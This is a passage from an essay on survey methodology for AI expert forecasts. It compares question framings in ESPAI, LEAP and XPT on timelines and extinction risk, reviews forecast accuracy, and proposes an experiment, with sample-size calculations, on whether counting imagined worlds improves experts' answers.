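|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
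| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

For tasks, people who were given fixed probabilities and asked to name years gave a 10% chance within 5 years and an even chance within 20. People who were given fixed years and asked to name probabilities gave a 10% chance within 10 years and an even chance within 40. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, which gave an even chance after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities framing and 34 years in the fixed-years framing. The fixed-years framing also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. The researchers do not know which framing is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

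Changing "task" to "occupation" had an even larger effect. The estimated chance that machines can do all human work within 20 years was 50% or 30% for tasks, depending on the framing, and 2% for occupations. With both framings combined, the estimated chance reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The gap was also more than 60 years in the two earlier waves, so it isn't a fluke of one sample. Grace and colleagues list differences between the questions that may contribute to the gap. From testing, they also suspect that some people pictured physical work only when they thought about occupations, or took the occupation question to be about adoption, although its wording ruled that out.

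The preceding questions may have contributed. People in the occupation group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for automating all jobs. An expert asked in how many of 1,000 worlds machines can do every job by 2043 would still have that job in mind.

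Adamczewski combines the task and occupation questions into a single forecast, partly because the task question has received far more publicity. The combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Combining the questions makes it harder to quote only the convenient number, but the resulting curve describes almost nobody's opinion, since it averages answers to questions that people evidently understood differently.

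Jørgensen's experiments offer a closer parallel to the difference between the two time framings. Software developers were overconfident when they chose a range to match 90% confidence, a task similar to the fixed-probabilities framing, and better calibrated when they put a probability on a fixed range, which is similar to the fixed-years framing. ESPAI's answers have the pattern this would predict. For tasks, the median answers in the fixed-probabilities framing put 80% of the probability between 5 and 50 years away, while the median answer in the fixed-years framing put half of it more than 40 years away.

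This is a reason to trust probabilities for given years somewhat more, but a weak one for AI, because the developers were estimating maintenance tasks, which they had done many times before. Outcomes on AI milestones wouldn't quickly show which framing to trust either. If progress continues to beat expectations, the framing that produces earlier dates will look better, even if its advantage comes from people giving ranges that are too narrow.

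### When the answer might be "never"

A survey about another subject found no such effect. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 when an AI system would have experiences of its own, such as seeing or feeling pain. Some gave probabilities for given dates and others gave years for given probabilities:

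| Median answer | AI researchers | American public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year with a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year with a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

Dreksler and colleagues also fitted a curve to each person's answers, and the middle of these curves did not differ significantly between the framings (p = 0.88). So asking for probabilities instead of years does not always produce the large effect seen in ESPAI.

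The framings still disagree at the far end. Researchers gave a 70% chance by 2100 when asked for a probability, but named 2100 as the year with a 90% chance. The public's answers clash more, with 60% by 2100 in one framing and 90% by 2075 in the other. One likely cause is that people who had to name years could not answer "never". In a separate question, the median researcher put a 10% chance on AI systems never having subjective experience, and the average was 29%. Anyone who puts more than 10% on "never" can't truthfully name a year by which the chance reaches 90%, so many people must have written down a year that they didn't believe. (ESPAI accepted "never" as an answer, and the researchers converted it to 100 million years.)

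LEAP has dealt with this by splitting the question. In the spring of 2026, panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. They then gave the year in which they would expect this if it happens. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050. The new wording also avoids the confusion over vote shares in LEAP's earlier scenario question, because panelists give the probability of a majority, not its size.

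But the second number is easy to misread. An expert who gives exactly these answers puts only a 40% chance on general intelligence by 2050, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5%. The median expert reached a conditional chance of 75% in 2065, so this expert would reach an overall chance of 50% around 2058. Counting worlds might make this clearer. Out of 1,000 worlds, 800 get general intelligence by 2100 and 400 of those get it by 2050, so most of the 1,000 don't have it by then.

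### Is losing control more likely than any AI disaster?

ESPAI also randomly gave each person one of three questions about extinction, all asking for a single probability. A fourth question, which everybody answered, asked people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run effect, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Grace and colleagues report the results for 2023:

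| Outcome | People | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| High-level machine intelligence has an extremely bad effect | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

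The probability in the second row should not be higher than in the first. People can only fail to control advanced AI if somebody builds it, so a disaster from loss of control seems to be one kind of disaster caused by AI advances. The first row also covers other kinds, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus, so its probability should be higher if people take those seriously at all.

Because the groups were random, we can check whether chance explains the reversal. The means differ by 3.2 points. The standard error, which measures how much such a difference would typically vary from one random split to another, comes from the standard deviations of the two groups (23 and 26 points) and their sizes:

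√(23² / 1,321 + 26² / 661) ≈ 1.2

The difference is therefore about 2.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one that large less than 1% of the time. The 2022 survey had the same reversal, with means of 15.7% and 20.5%, but it had only about 150 people per group. Its difference of 4.8 points had a standard error of 2.7 points, so it would not be convincing by itself.

The medians of 5% and 10% exaggerate the effect. In the first group, the median was 5% and 47% answered 10% or more, so hardly anyone can have answered between 5% and 10%. The median therefore jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as a few more people in every hundred answer 10% or more. The share who did so was only about 4 points higher in the control group, with a standard error of 2.4 points.

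So the average respondent's answer was somewhat incoherent if one event really is a case of the other. There are at least two readings on which it isn't. First, respondents may take "causing" strictly. Somebody who thinks of AI as a tool may blame the disaster on human failure and not on AI advances, in which case the control question covers disasters that the other question leaves out. Second, respondents may read the control question as conditional, asking how likely a disaster is *if* people can't control advanced AI, and the answer to that could easily be higher. If 13% of the group asked the control question read it this way and gave 40% on average, while the rest answered like the other group, the mean would rise by about 3 points, which is nearly the whole difference.

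The ordinary conjunction fallacy is also a good explanation. "Inability to control" suggests how the disaster would happen, just as a hypothetical invasion of Poland gave forecasters in 1982 a reason for a break in diplomatic relations. We can't separate these explanations using the survey data, and I would not put much weight on any one of them. An interviewer could separate them by asking a few dozen researchers what they thought each question meant.

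AI Impacts relies on the same nesting when it interprets the results. It argues that if some people put at least 5% on a disaster within 100 years, and others put at least 5% on a more specific version, the whole group must put at least 5% on a disaster of any kind at any time. Coherent people would answer this way, but the same reasoning implies that the median for the broader question about AI advances should be at least 10%, because the control question had a median of 10%. The actual median was 5%. The claim that the typical researcher gives about 5% still holds, because three of the four medians are 5%. The means vary much more.

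The biggest gap in the means is between the question with five outcomes and the others. Its mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, while the three extinction questions averaged about 16.6%, mostly from the same people. The five-outcome question had the lower mean even though "extremely bad" should cover extinction and probably most kinds of disempowerment. Part of the gap may be real, as AI could cause a disaster without ever reaching high-level machine intelligence. But the format probably also lowered the answers. Someone who writes "50%" to mean "who knows?" on a direct question has to reconsider when the other four outcomes must share the remaining 50%.

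An expert who distributes 1,000 hypothetical worlds among five outcomes would probably also give fewer to extinction than the expert's direct answer implies. A researcher who compared the two answers might attribute the difference to asking about worlds, when dividing 100% among the same outcomes would have had a similar effect.

### Does 5% mean 5%?

AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that ESPAI's 5% meant something much smaller. The XPT's public follow-up had raised that possibility, because new examples and a new scale lowered the median there by nearly six powers of ten. But someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% and who feels obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if all of those answers also meant tiny numbers. And if seeing examples of rare events lowered people's estimates, people who had thought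 a lot about the issue should give low figures, but their median was 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it.

The first argument counts against rounding, but it doesn't rule out people choosing 5%, without rounding, because it sounds like a modest way of saying "unlikely but possible". The last argument is weaker than it looks because, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, worry about AI can lead people to think about it. AI Impacts also correctly points out that nobody has shown that the lower figures are more reliable. The same applies to any lower figures that a frequency question might produce.

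Asking a different group the same question doesn't help separate the effect of wording from differences in opinion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organizers of a public event at Harvard asked the audience ESPAI's question about AI advances. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, answered more than two years after the researchers, and picked from ranges instead of writing a number. The question also had an added remark about AI development continuing unimpeded. Any of these differences could have raised the answers, but most of the gap probably comes from who attended.

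A single percentage also hides what the expert assumes about the pace of progress. In LEAP's ninth round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people is under different scenarios. The median expert gave 2% by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose two experts accept both figures and ignore any scenario in between. If one thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance and the other thinks it has an 80% chance, their overall probabilities would be 3.6% and 8.4%. They would seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is, when they disagree only about how likely rapid progress is. Asking about 1,000 worlds would produce 36 and 84, with the same ambiguity.

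### How accurate have ordinary forecasts been?

Some single-case forecasts about AI can already be checked. AI's Olympiad gold surprised the XPT's specialists, and the tournament's forecasters also underestimated AI progress on three standard tests of solving mathematics problems, answering questions on academic subjects and understanding long texts.

People who follow AI closely have done better on short horizons. At the start of 2025, 421 volunteers, recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media, forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they were not typical AI experts. Epoch AI, a research organization, compared their median forecasts with the results:

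| What they forecast | Level when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
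| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Of the forecasts for the five tests, two were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. That is a good record for a year in which the best scores on some tests rose many times over. The forecasters were much further off on revenue, predicting about half the actual figure.

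They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models acting autonomously. All three ratings rose, and OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion. The Brier score for the three is (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.1225) / 3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three events at one company are too few to show poor calibration, particularly because one very capable model can raise several ratings at once.

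LEAP's experts have tended to expect less progress. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, they forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the median forecast for 2030 about five years early. One reader noted that the section had only 15 problems at the time, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the best earlier models had each solved one. The jump was still much larger than the experts expected for the whole of 2026.

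The same thing nearly happened in the spring of 2026. Experts forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The evaluator METR's figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

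The hardest milestone was solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In 2023, ESPAI's respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem of this kind within 27 years, by about 2050. In 2025, LEAP's experts put the chance that AI would solve one, or significantly help to, at 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, as Bazir reported in AIgazine. Researchers used AI to prove one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, after both surveys.

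LEAP's question counted significant help from AI, so the proof resolves it as yes. The 20% forecast has a squared error of 0.64, and the 60% forecast has 0.16. ESPAI's stricter version required AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans", and how far the proof satisfies that depends on what people contributed. Either way, the milestone came far sooner than the typical expert expected. As with Olympiad gold, one such miss is compatible with good calibration.

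### Misses that come together

Adding up these results is not enough to show that AI experts are badly calibrated about progress, because the outcomes are not independent. The same faster progress that helps AI write programs also helps it do mathematics, so these real milestones raise the same problem as the worlds that share a fact.

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 25% chance that progress will be fast. If it is, each of ten milestones has an 80% chance of arriving by its deadline, and otherwise each has a 10% chance. The expert's probability for each milestone is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 10%, or 27.5%. If the milestones were independent, a calibrated forecaster giving these probabilities would see eight or more arrive on time only about once in 1,200 times. Under this expert's beliefs, the chance is about one in six, because fast progress would make each milestone likely.

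So ten forecasts that were all too low may reflect a single mistake about the speed of progress, or even an accurate forecast followed by a less likely outcome. Judging the experts would require forecasts from several periods in which progress went differently, and there have been few such periods.

This doesn't excuse LEAP's forecast for the programming test, which a model matched within weeks. But it means that a researcher can't test a frequency question on AI milestones simply by collecting many milestones in one year. If progress that year is fast, the wording that produced higher numbers will look more accurate, and if it's slow, the other wording will.

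### Which of these errors could a frequency question correct?

The clearest candidate is a mistake that the published results leave out. Grace and colleagues removed 555 of roughly 17,800 answers (about 3%), from 206 people, because the probability of a milestone fell over time. It can't fall, since a milestone that has happened by 2033 has also happened by 2043. They removed another 117 answers in which the probabilities for the three dates added up to 100%, from people who had made the first mistake elsewhere in the survey. Those people seem to have divided 100% among the dates, as if the milestone could happen at only one of them.

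A frequency question could prevent both mistakes by asking how many of 1,000 worlds have reached the milestone by 2033, and then how many of the same worlds have reached it by 2043, including the ones already counted. The evidence on nested groups suggests this would help. But a percentage question that reminds people to include the earlier years might help too, and either question would improve only a few per cent of the answers.

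The reversal between loss of control and AI advances is harder to fix, because no individual saw both questions. Asking for counts often failed to remove the conjunction error when one group of students estimated the number of bank tellers and another estimated the number of feminist bank tellers. An AI survey that showed each expert only one extinction question would probably get a similar reversal, even if it asked for a number of possible worlds. Asking each expert both questions, in either format, would let them notice the reversal and would also show which experts don't regard one event as part of the other.

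Counting worlds wouldn't resolve the disagreement between the fixed-year and fixed-probability framings, because the researcher would still have to choose between them. The question could be "In how many of 1,000 worlds can AI do every task by 2043?" or "By what year can AI do every task in 500 of the 1,000 worlds?" The second may be harder to answer. Counting worlds wouldn't close the gap between tasks and occupations either, because that gap comes from what people think the words mean, and they would interpret the words the same way in each imagined world.

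The underestimates of progress are mistakes about AI itself, and imagining 1,000 worlds gives an expert no new information about next year's models. Counting past cases might have helped, depending on which cases. Many of the volunteers who forecast revenue extrapolated past growth of two or three times a year. Their survey also gave them an outdated starting figure, but even tripling the true revenue rate at the end of 2024, which Epoch AI estimates at about $6.4 billion, gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew nearly fivefold, so a careful count of earlier growth rates would still have produced a forecast that was much too low.

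Counting past forecasting errors looks more promising. In September 2025, two months before LEAP's panel made its forecasts for the programming test, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the XPT's forecasters had underestimated AI on every benchmark it highlighted. An expert asked first to count how many of those earlier forecasts were too low might have given an answer above 14%. The correction can't be a fixed rule, though. Adding ten points to every forecast for 2025 would have brought the cybersecurity forecast closer to the result but raised the software forecast, already seven points too high, to 98%.

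## How could the matter be tested on AI experts, and how should they be asked until then?

Testing whether AI experts forecast better when they count worlds requires asking many of them the same questions in different forms. The Forecasting Research Institute seems open to this, since the LEAP author who replied in November 2025 to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* asked readers for ideas for experiments on the panel.

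### Six groups of experts

The researchers would randomly assign each expert to one of three ways of answering. Half of the experts in each group would also see a few example risks, so there would be six groups in all. The question about extinction might look like this:

| Form | Question | Examples, for half of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | What is the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100? ___% | A coin lands heads: 50%. A die lands on 5: 16.7%. A person dies in a car accident during their life: 1%. A person dies from lightning during their life: 0.0003% |
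| Count | Imagine 1,000 worlds like ours. In how many does AI cause human extinction by 2100? | The same four risks: 500 of 1,000, 167 of 1,000, 10 of 1,000, 3 of 1,000,000 |
| 1 in X | There is a 1 in ___ chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. | The same four risks: 1 in 2, 1 in 6, 1 in 100, 1 in 300,000 |

This would separate the effect of the scale from the effect of the examples, which the XPT's public follow-up changed together. All three groups have to be able to express the same probabilities, or answers on the coarsest form will differ just because it is coarser. The percentage box should accept decimals, and anyone in the count group who answers 0 or 1 should get the same question about 1,000,000 worlds.

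The groups' instructions need to match too. In their survey, Dreksler and colleagues explained what percentages mean before asking for any, for example that something 50% likely is as likely to happen as not. If only the percentage group got such an explanation, it might do better because it understood the task.

Before the experiment, a dozen experts should answer while thinking aloud, as AI Impacts has people do when it tests ESPAI's questions. This would show what they hold fixed when they picture worlds like ours. Using language models to imitate experts would be cheaper. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a workshop of 22 specialists wanted to explore the idea because suitable human experts are scarce. Simulated experts might catch a confusing sentence, but they can't replace the experiment, because it tests how people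 react to the wording.

Another group could answer "In what percentage of worlds like ours does AI cause human extinction?", to separate the effect of picturing many worlds from the effect of writing whole numbers. This group would be worth adding only if the count group does better, because otherwise there is no improvement to explain.

### What to ask, and what to measure

The first set of questions should be about AI capabilities and resolve within a year, such as whether the best published score on a given test will reach 80% by 31 December 2027. All the groups should get the same questions, so that luck in the outcomes affects them equally. The researchers also need many questions. Even if experts correctly give 40 independent events a 20% chance each, the share that happens will typically differ from 20% by about 6 percentage points. The XPT produced 38 resolved questions in about three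 years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Researchers can get more questions by asking about several scores on the same test (60%, 70%, 80%, 90%), but these outcomes are far from independent. They would have to repeat the experiment over several years, because in a single year of fast AI progress the form of question that produces higher numbers will look more accurate.

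The Brier score should be the main measure of accuracy, with calibration alongside it. For very unlikely events, Karger and colleagues recommend the log score, which penalizes a forecaster by −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability they gave to what actually happened. Suppose that an event has a true chance of 0.1%, and that one expert says 0.1% and another says 2%. The average penalties are:

| | Says 0.1% | Says 2% |
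|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0010 | 0.0014 |
| Log score | 0.008 | 0.024 |

The second expert does about a third worse on the Brier score and three times worse on the log score. But an expert who answers 0 for something that then happens gets an infinite penalty on the log score, so the researchers should decide in advance how to treat zeros, for instance by replacing each with half the smallest nonzero answer the form allows.

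The second set consists of nested pairs, such as extinction by 2050 and extinction by 2100. Some experts should answer both questions of a pair, on separate pages, and the rest should answer only one. The researchers can then count the experts who contradict themselves, and check whether those who see only the narrower question give higher answers than those who see only the broader one. The page layout must be the same in every version of the survey, because showing that one outcome lies inside another may help experts avoid contradictions whether they answer in frequencies or probabilities. Rounding can hide contradictions, since an expert who rounds both answers to 5% will appear consistent. The researchers should therefore also report how many experts rate the narrower event at least twice as probable as the broader one, a gap that rounding is less likely to hide.

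The question about extinction comes last. The researchers will have no outcome to score the answers against, so they can only compare how high and how far apart the answers are.

They should write down what each result would mean before they collect any data. Cruickshank (2018), in *Does the Elicitation Mode Matter?*, is a useful model. This thesis compared face-to-face interviews with an online survey, using students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and listed a measure and an expected result for each of its research questions. (Where the two could be compared directly, there was no significant difference, which is some reassurance that an online survey would do.) For the AI experiment, the list might be:

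| Aim | Measure | Would favour counting worlds | Would suggest only a scale effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Brier score, log score and calibration on the capability questions | The count group does better, even after the researchers shift all groups' answers to the same average | The advantage disappears after the shift |
| Less spread | Spread in points and in log-odds | Smaller on both, with no loss of accuracy | Smaller in points only |
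| Coherence within people | Share of experts who rate the narrower event higher | Fewer contradictions than in the percentage group, including large ones | The difference comes from rounding |
| Coherence between people | Average for the narrower event minus average for the broader one, from different experts | The narrower event no longer gets the higher average | It still does, at lower numbers |
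| Level of extinction forecasts | Median in each group | None, as nobody knows the right answer | The count and 1-in-X groups both move away from the percentage group |

The shift in the first row matters because a question form could improve scores just by lowering everyone's answers. If lower answers proved more accurate year after year, a researcher could keep asking for percentages and adjust them afterwards.

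Even if counting worlds clearly improved forecasts on the capability questions, that would not show that it improves forecasts of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to learn more about how the two kinds of forecast are related when the XPT's questions for 2030 resolve.

### How many experts would it take?

The number depends on how much the answers vary and on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. For two groups of equal size, each needs about

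*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

people. Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the answers and *δ* is the difference in means to detect. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, meaning that the test would find a difference only 5% of the time if there were none. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really is of size *δ*.

Grace and colleagues report that answers to the main extinction question in ESPAI's 2023 round had a standard deviation of 23 points. To detect a difference of 5 points, each group needs 2 × 7.84 × 529 / 25, or about 330 people, so six groups would need about 2,000. In that round, 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part. At that response rate, a study would have to invite about 13,000 people. Paying each participant $50, as ESPAI did, would cost about $100,000.

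Few surveys of AI experts are this large. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study that used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously and revise after feedback, recruited 272. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), the journal version of the ESPAI paper, gives 59 as the number of XPT participants who specialized in AI, nuclear weapons or biological risk. If their answers varied as much as ESPAI's, these surveys could detect the following differences with 80% power:

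| | Experts | Smallest detectable difference, two groups | Smallest detectable difference, six groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023, the three extinction questions | 2,637 | 2.5 points | 4.3 points |
| LEAP, second wave | 277 | 7.7 points | 13.4 points |
| Delphi study | 272 | 7.8 points | 13.5 points |
| XPT specialists | 59 | 16.8 points | 29 points |

The average answer in ESPAI was only 16.2%, so no question format could have lowered it by 29 points. Even the median is uncertain in a group as small as the XPT's. Grace and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the AI specialists' median of 3%.

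These figures are for differences in percentage points, which mostly reflect people with high answers. A form that moved everybody from 0.1% to 0.01% would hardly change the mean. The same survey could detect such a change much more easily if the answers were compared in log-odds. The middle half of the XPT specialists' answers spanned about 4.0 in log-odds, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 if the answers follow a bell curve. Detecting a tenfold change in everybody's odds would then take only about 26 people per group, and a twofold change about 290. LEAP could therefore detect a tenfold change even with six groups of 46, but a twofold change would need a survey closer in size to ESPAI.

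Testing whether frequencies reduce contradictions would take a sample of intermediate size. If 20% of the percentage group rated a narrower event as more likely than a broader one that includes it, detecting a fall to 10% in the frequency group would take about 200 people per group. Nobody knows how often AI experts make this mistake, so a pilot study would have to measure that first.

If the examples shift answers on all three forms equally, the researchers can pool the two groups that get each form. They would then need 330 people per form, or about 1,000 in all. But the XPT result raises the question of whether examples matter more with some scales than with others. Detecting a 5-point difference between two forms in the effect of the examples takes about 660 people per group, or about 4,000 for all six.

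ESPAI could run a large part of this and still ask its old question. If AI Impacts used its usual description of the disaster in all six groups, the people who answer in percentages without examples would be answering the old question. If the other five groups had 332 people each, 977 of the 2,637 would be left for the old question, and the standard error of its mean would rise only from 0.63 to 0.74 points. AI Impacts would have to drop the other two versions of the extinction question for a year. The capability questions would fit better in LEAP, because when ESPAI asks how likely a milestone is by a given date, the dates are usually 10, 20 and 50 years away.

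### Asking each expert in both forms

If every expert answers in both forms, the researchers can compare people with themselves, and most of the disagreement between experts drops out. The total number of people needed falls from 664 to

332 × (1 − *r*),

where *r* is the correlation between people's answers in the two forms. If *r* is 0.8, for example, 66 people are enough, which is a tenth of the original number.

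An expert who has just written 5% can convert it to 50 out of 1,000 when asked for a frequency. If the same experts answer both forms, their answers could therefore show no difference, even if the form affects experts who are asked only once. If the form would shift answers by 5 points but 60% of the experts convert, the average shift would be only 2 points, and detecting it would take about six times as many people as detecting the full shift.

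One way around this is to survey people twice, a few months apart. The researchers assign each person to one form in the first survey, then in the second, half of each group switches to another form while the other half repeats the same one. The first survey gives a clean comparison between groups, whatever happens later. The people who repeat a form show how much answers change even when the form stays the same. Sarma and colleagues note that asking the same panel repeatedly may help to separate real changes of mind from noise, and the same applies here.

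A similar study, *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), compared forecasts that give probabilities for fixed ranges with forecasts that give the values matching fixed probabilities. It used simulated data and answers from 1,147 participants who completed five surveys. Karger co-wrote it, so people at the Forecasting Research Institute know how to run this kind of comparison.

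The main problem with spreading the surveys out is that people drop out. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's XPT announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If half the experts leave before the second survey, the researchers need twice as many at the start, and the ones who stay may be unusual. But the XPT required months of work, so two short surveys should lose fewer people.

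### What to ask in the meantime

Until somebody runs the experiment, the safest order is to ask a plain single-case question first and add anything else afterwards, so that the additions can't affect the first answer. The steps that follow are optional, and each has a drawback.

If a survey asks about imagined worlds, it should say what they share. Otherwise, some experts will assume that unknown facts, such as how hard it is to control advanced AI, are the same in every world, and others will let them vary. A clearer wording would be:

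> Imagine 1,000 ways that events could go from today. If you are unsure about something, such as how hard it is to control advanced AI, vary it across the 1,000 in proportion to how likely you think each possibility is. People and governments react as you expect they would. In how many of the 1,000 does AI cause human extinction by 2100?

An expert who thinks control is equally likely to be hard or easy would make it hard in 500 of 1,000 imagined cases, and the final count would then match the expert's single-case probability. But the wording is long, and the expert has to settle on the probabilities before counting anything. Researchers could also specify in the question how hard people try to prevent the disaster. The Delphi study asked about each risk under two scenarios, including one called "Pragmatic Mitigations", in which organizations and governments make cost-effective efforts. Specifying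 the effort makes the answers easier to compare, but using two scenarios doubles the number of questions.

Where real cases exist, they are better than imagined ones. A company could ask its engineers, "Of the next 1,000 tasks that people give this coding agent, in how many will it delete files that the user wanted to keep?" and then count. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which breaks down the risk that criminals misuse language models, experts estimate some quantities as frequencies, such as the number of attempts, and others as probabilities. A survey on hacking might ask both "How many attacks on hospitals will there be next year?" and "What is the probability that an attack succeeds?" This approach takes time, because somebody has to count and the experts have to answer more questions. The paper recommends not using experts' time on quantities that AI can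 barely change, such as the chance of success at a step that nearly always succeeds without it.

The survey should also let people give small answers. For percentages, it can use a box that accepts decimals. For counts, it can ask a follow-up question: "You answered 0 or 1. If there were 1,000,000 worlds instead, in how many would this happen?" Asking everyone about a million worlds from the start would be simpler, but such a large number may suggest that the event is very rare. Only people who already think so would see the follow-up. People may not be able to tell such small probabilities apart, so a reader shouldn't treat an answer of 3 in a million as more precise than "very unlikely".

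Experts can then check their answers in another form. For example:

> You answered 50 out of 1,000, which is 5%, or 1 in 20. Earlier, you gave the same disaster an 8% chance of happening by 2050. Would you like to change either answer?

This would catch mistakes with units as well as contradictions like the one in the example, where the shorter period has the higher probability. Ten checks of 20 seconds each would add more than three minutes to a survey like ESPAI, which takes about 15 minutes. Some experts will also change an answer just because "1 in 20" sounds alarming, so the researchers should keep both the first and the final answers. If most experts move towards the answer they gave in one form, that form is probably closer to what they believe, though not necessarily closer to the truth.

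Finally, researchers should publish the results for each form separately. Suppose the median is 5% among people who answer in percentages and 0.05% among people who answer in the form "1 in X". The ordinary average is about 2.5%, while the geometric mean, which suits ratios, is 0.5%. Neither number describes what either group said, and the choice of average changes the headline figure fivefold. Jackson and colleagues point out that when risk models with different assumptions give different numbers, comparing them shows which assumptions matter, and the same precautions may still work best in all of them. Survey researchers could likewise report whether the experts rank the risks in the same order in every form. Journalists will still pick whichever number they like, so researchers should say in advance which form will provide the headline figure.

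### Why keep the old question?

A flawed question can still show change if its bias stays about the same from one survey to the next. Between ESPAI's 2022 and 2023 rounds, respondents' average probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome fell from 14% to 9%. AI Impacts kept its questions almost identical, so the fall probably reflects a change in opinion or in who answered. If it had switched to counting worlds in 2023, nobody could have separated the effect of the new wording from the effect of a year of rapid change in AI.

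*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had this problem when it compared the event's audience with ESPAI's respondents, because it had changed both the question and the way of answering it. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided the problem in spring 2026 by repeating, for the first time, a question from LEAP's first wave in summer 2025.

The argument for repeating a question depends on its bias staying the same, which may not be true. ESPAI's median of 5% is now famous, and a researcher who has seen it in the news may simply repeat it. Answers to the plain question could then stay steady while opinions change. Asking a small random group in another form each year would help to reveal this. If the gap between the answers to the two forms grows, something other than opinion about AI is affecting at least one of them. But with 330 people in the second group, an increase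 of less than 5 points could easily go unnoticed.
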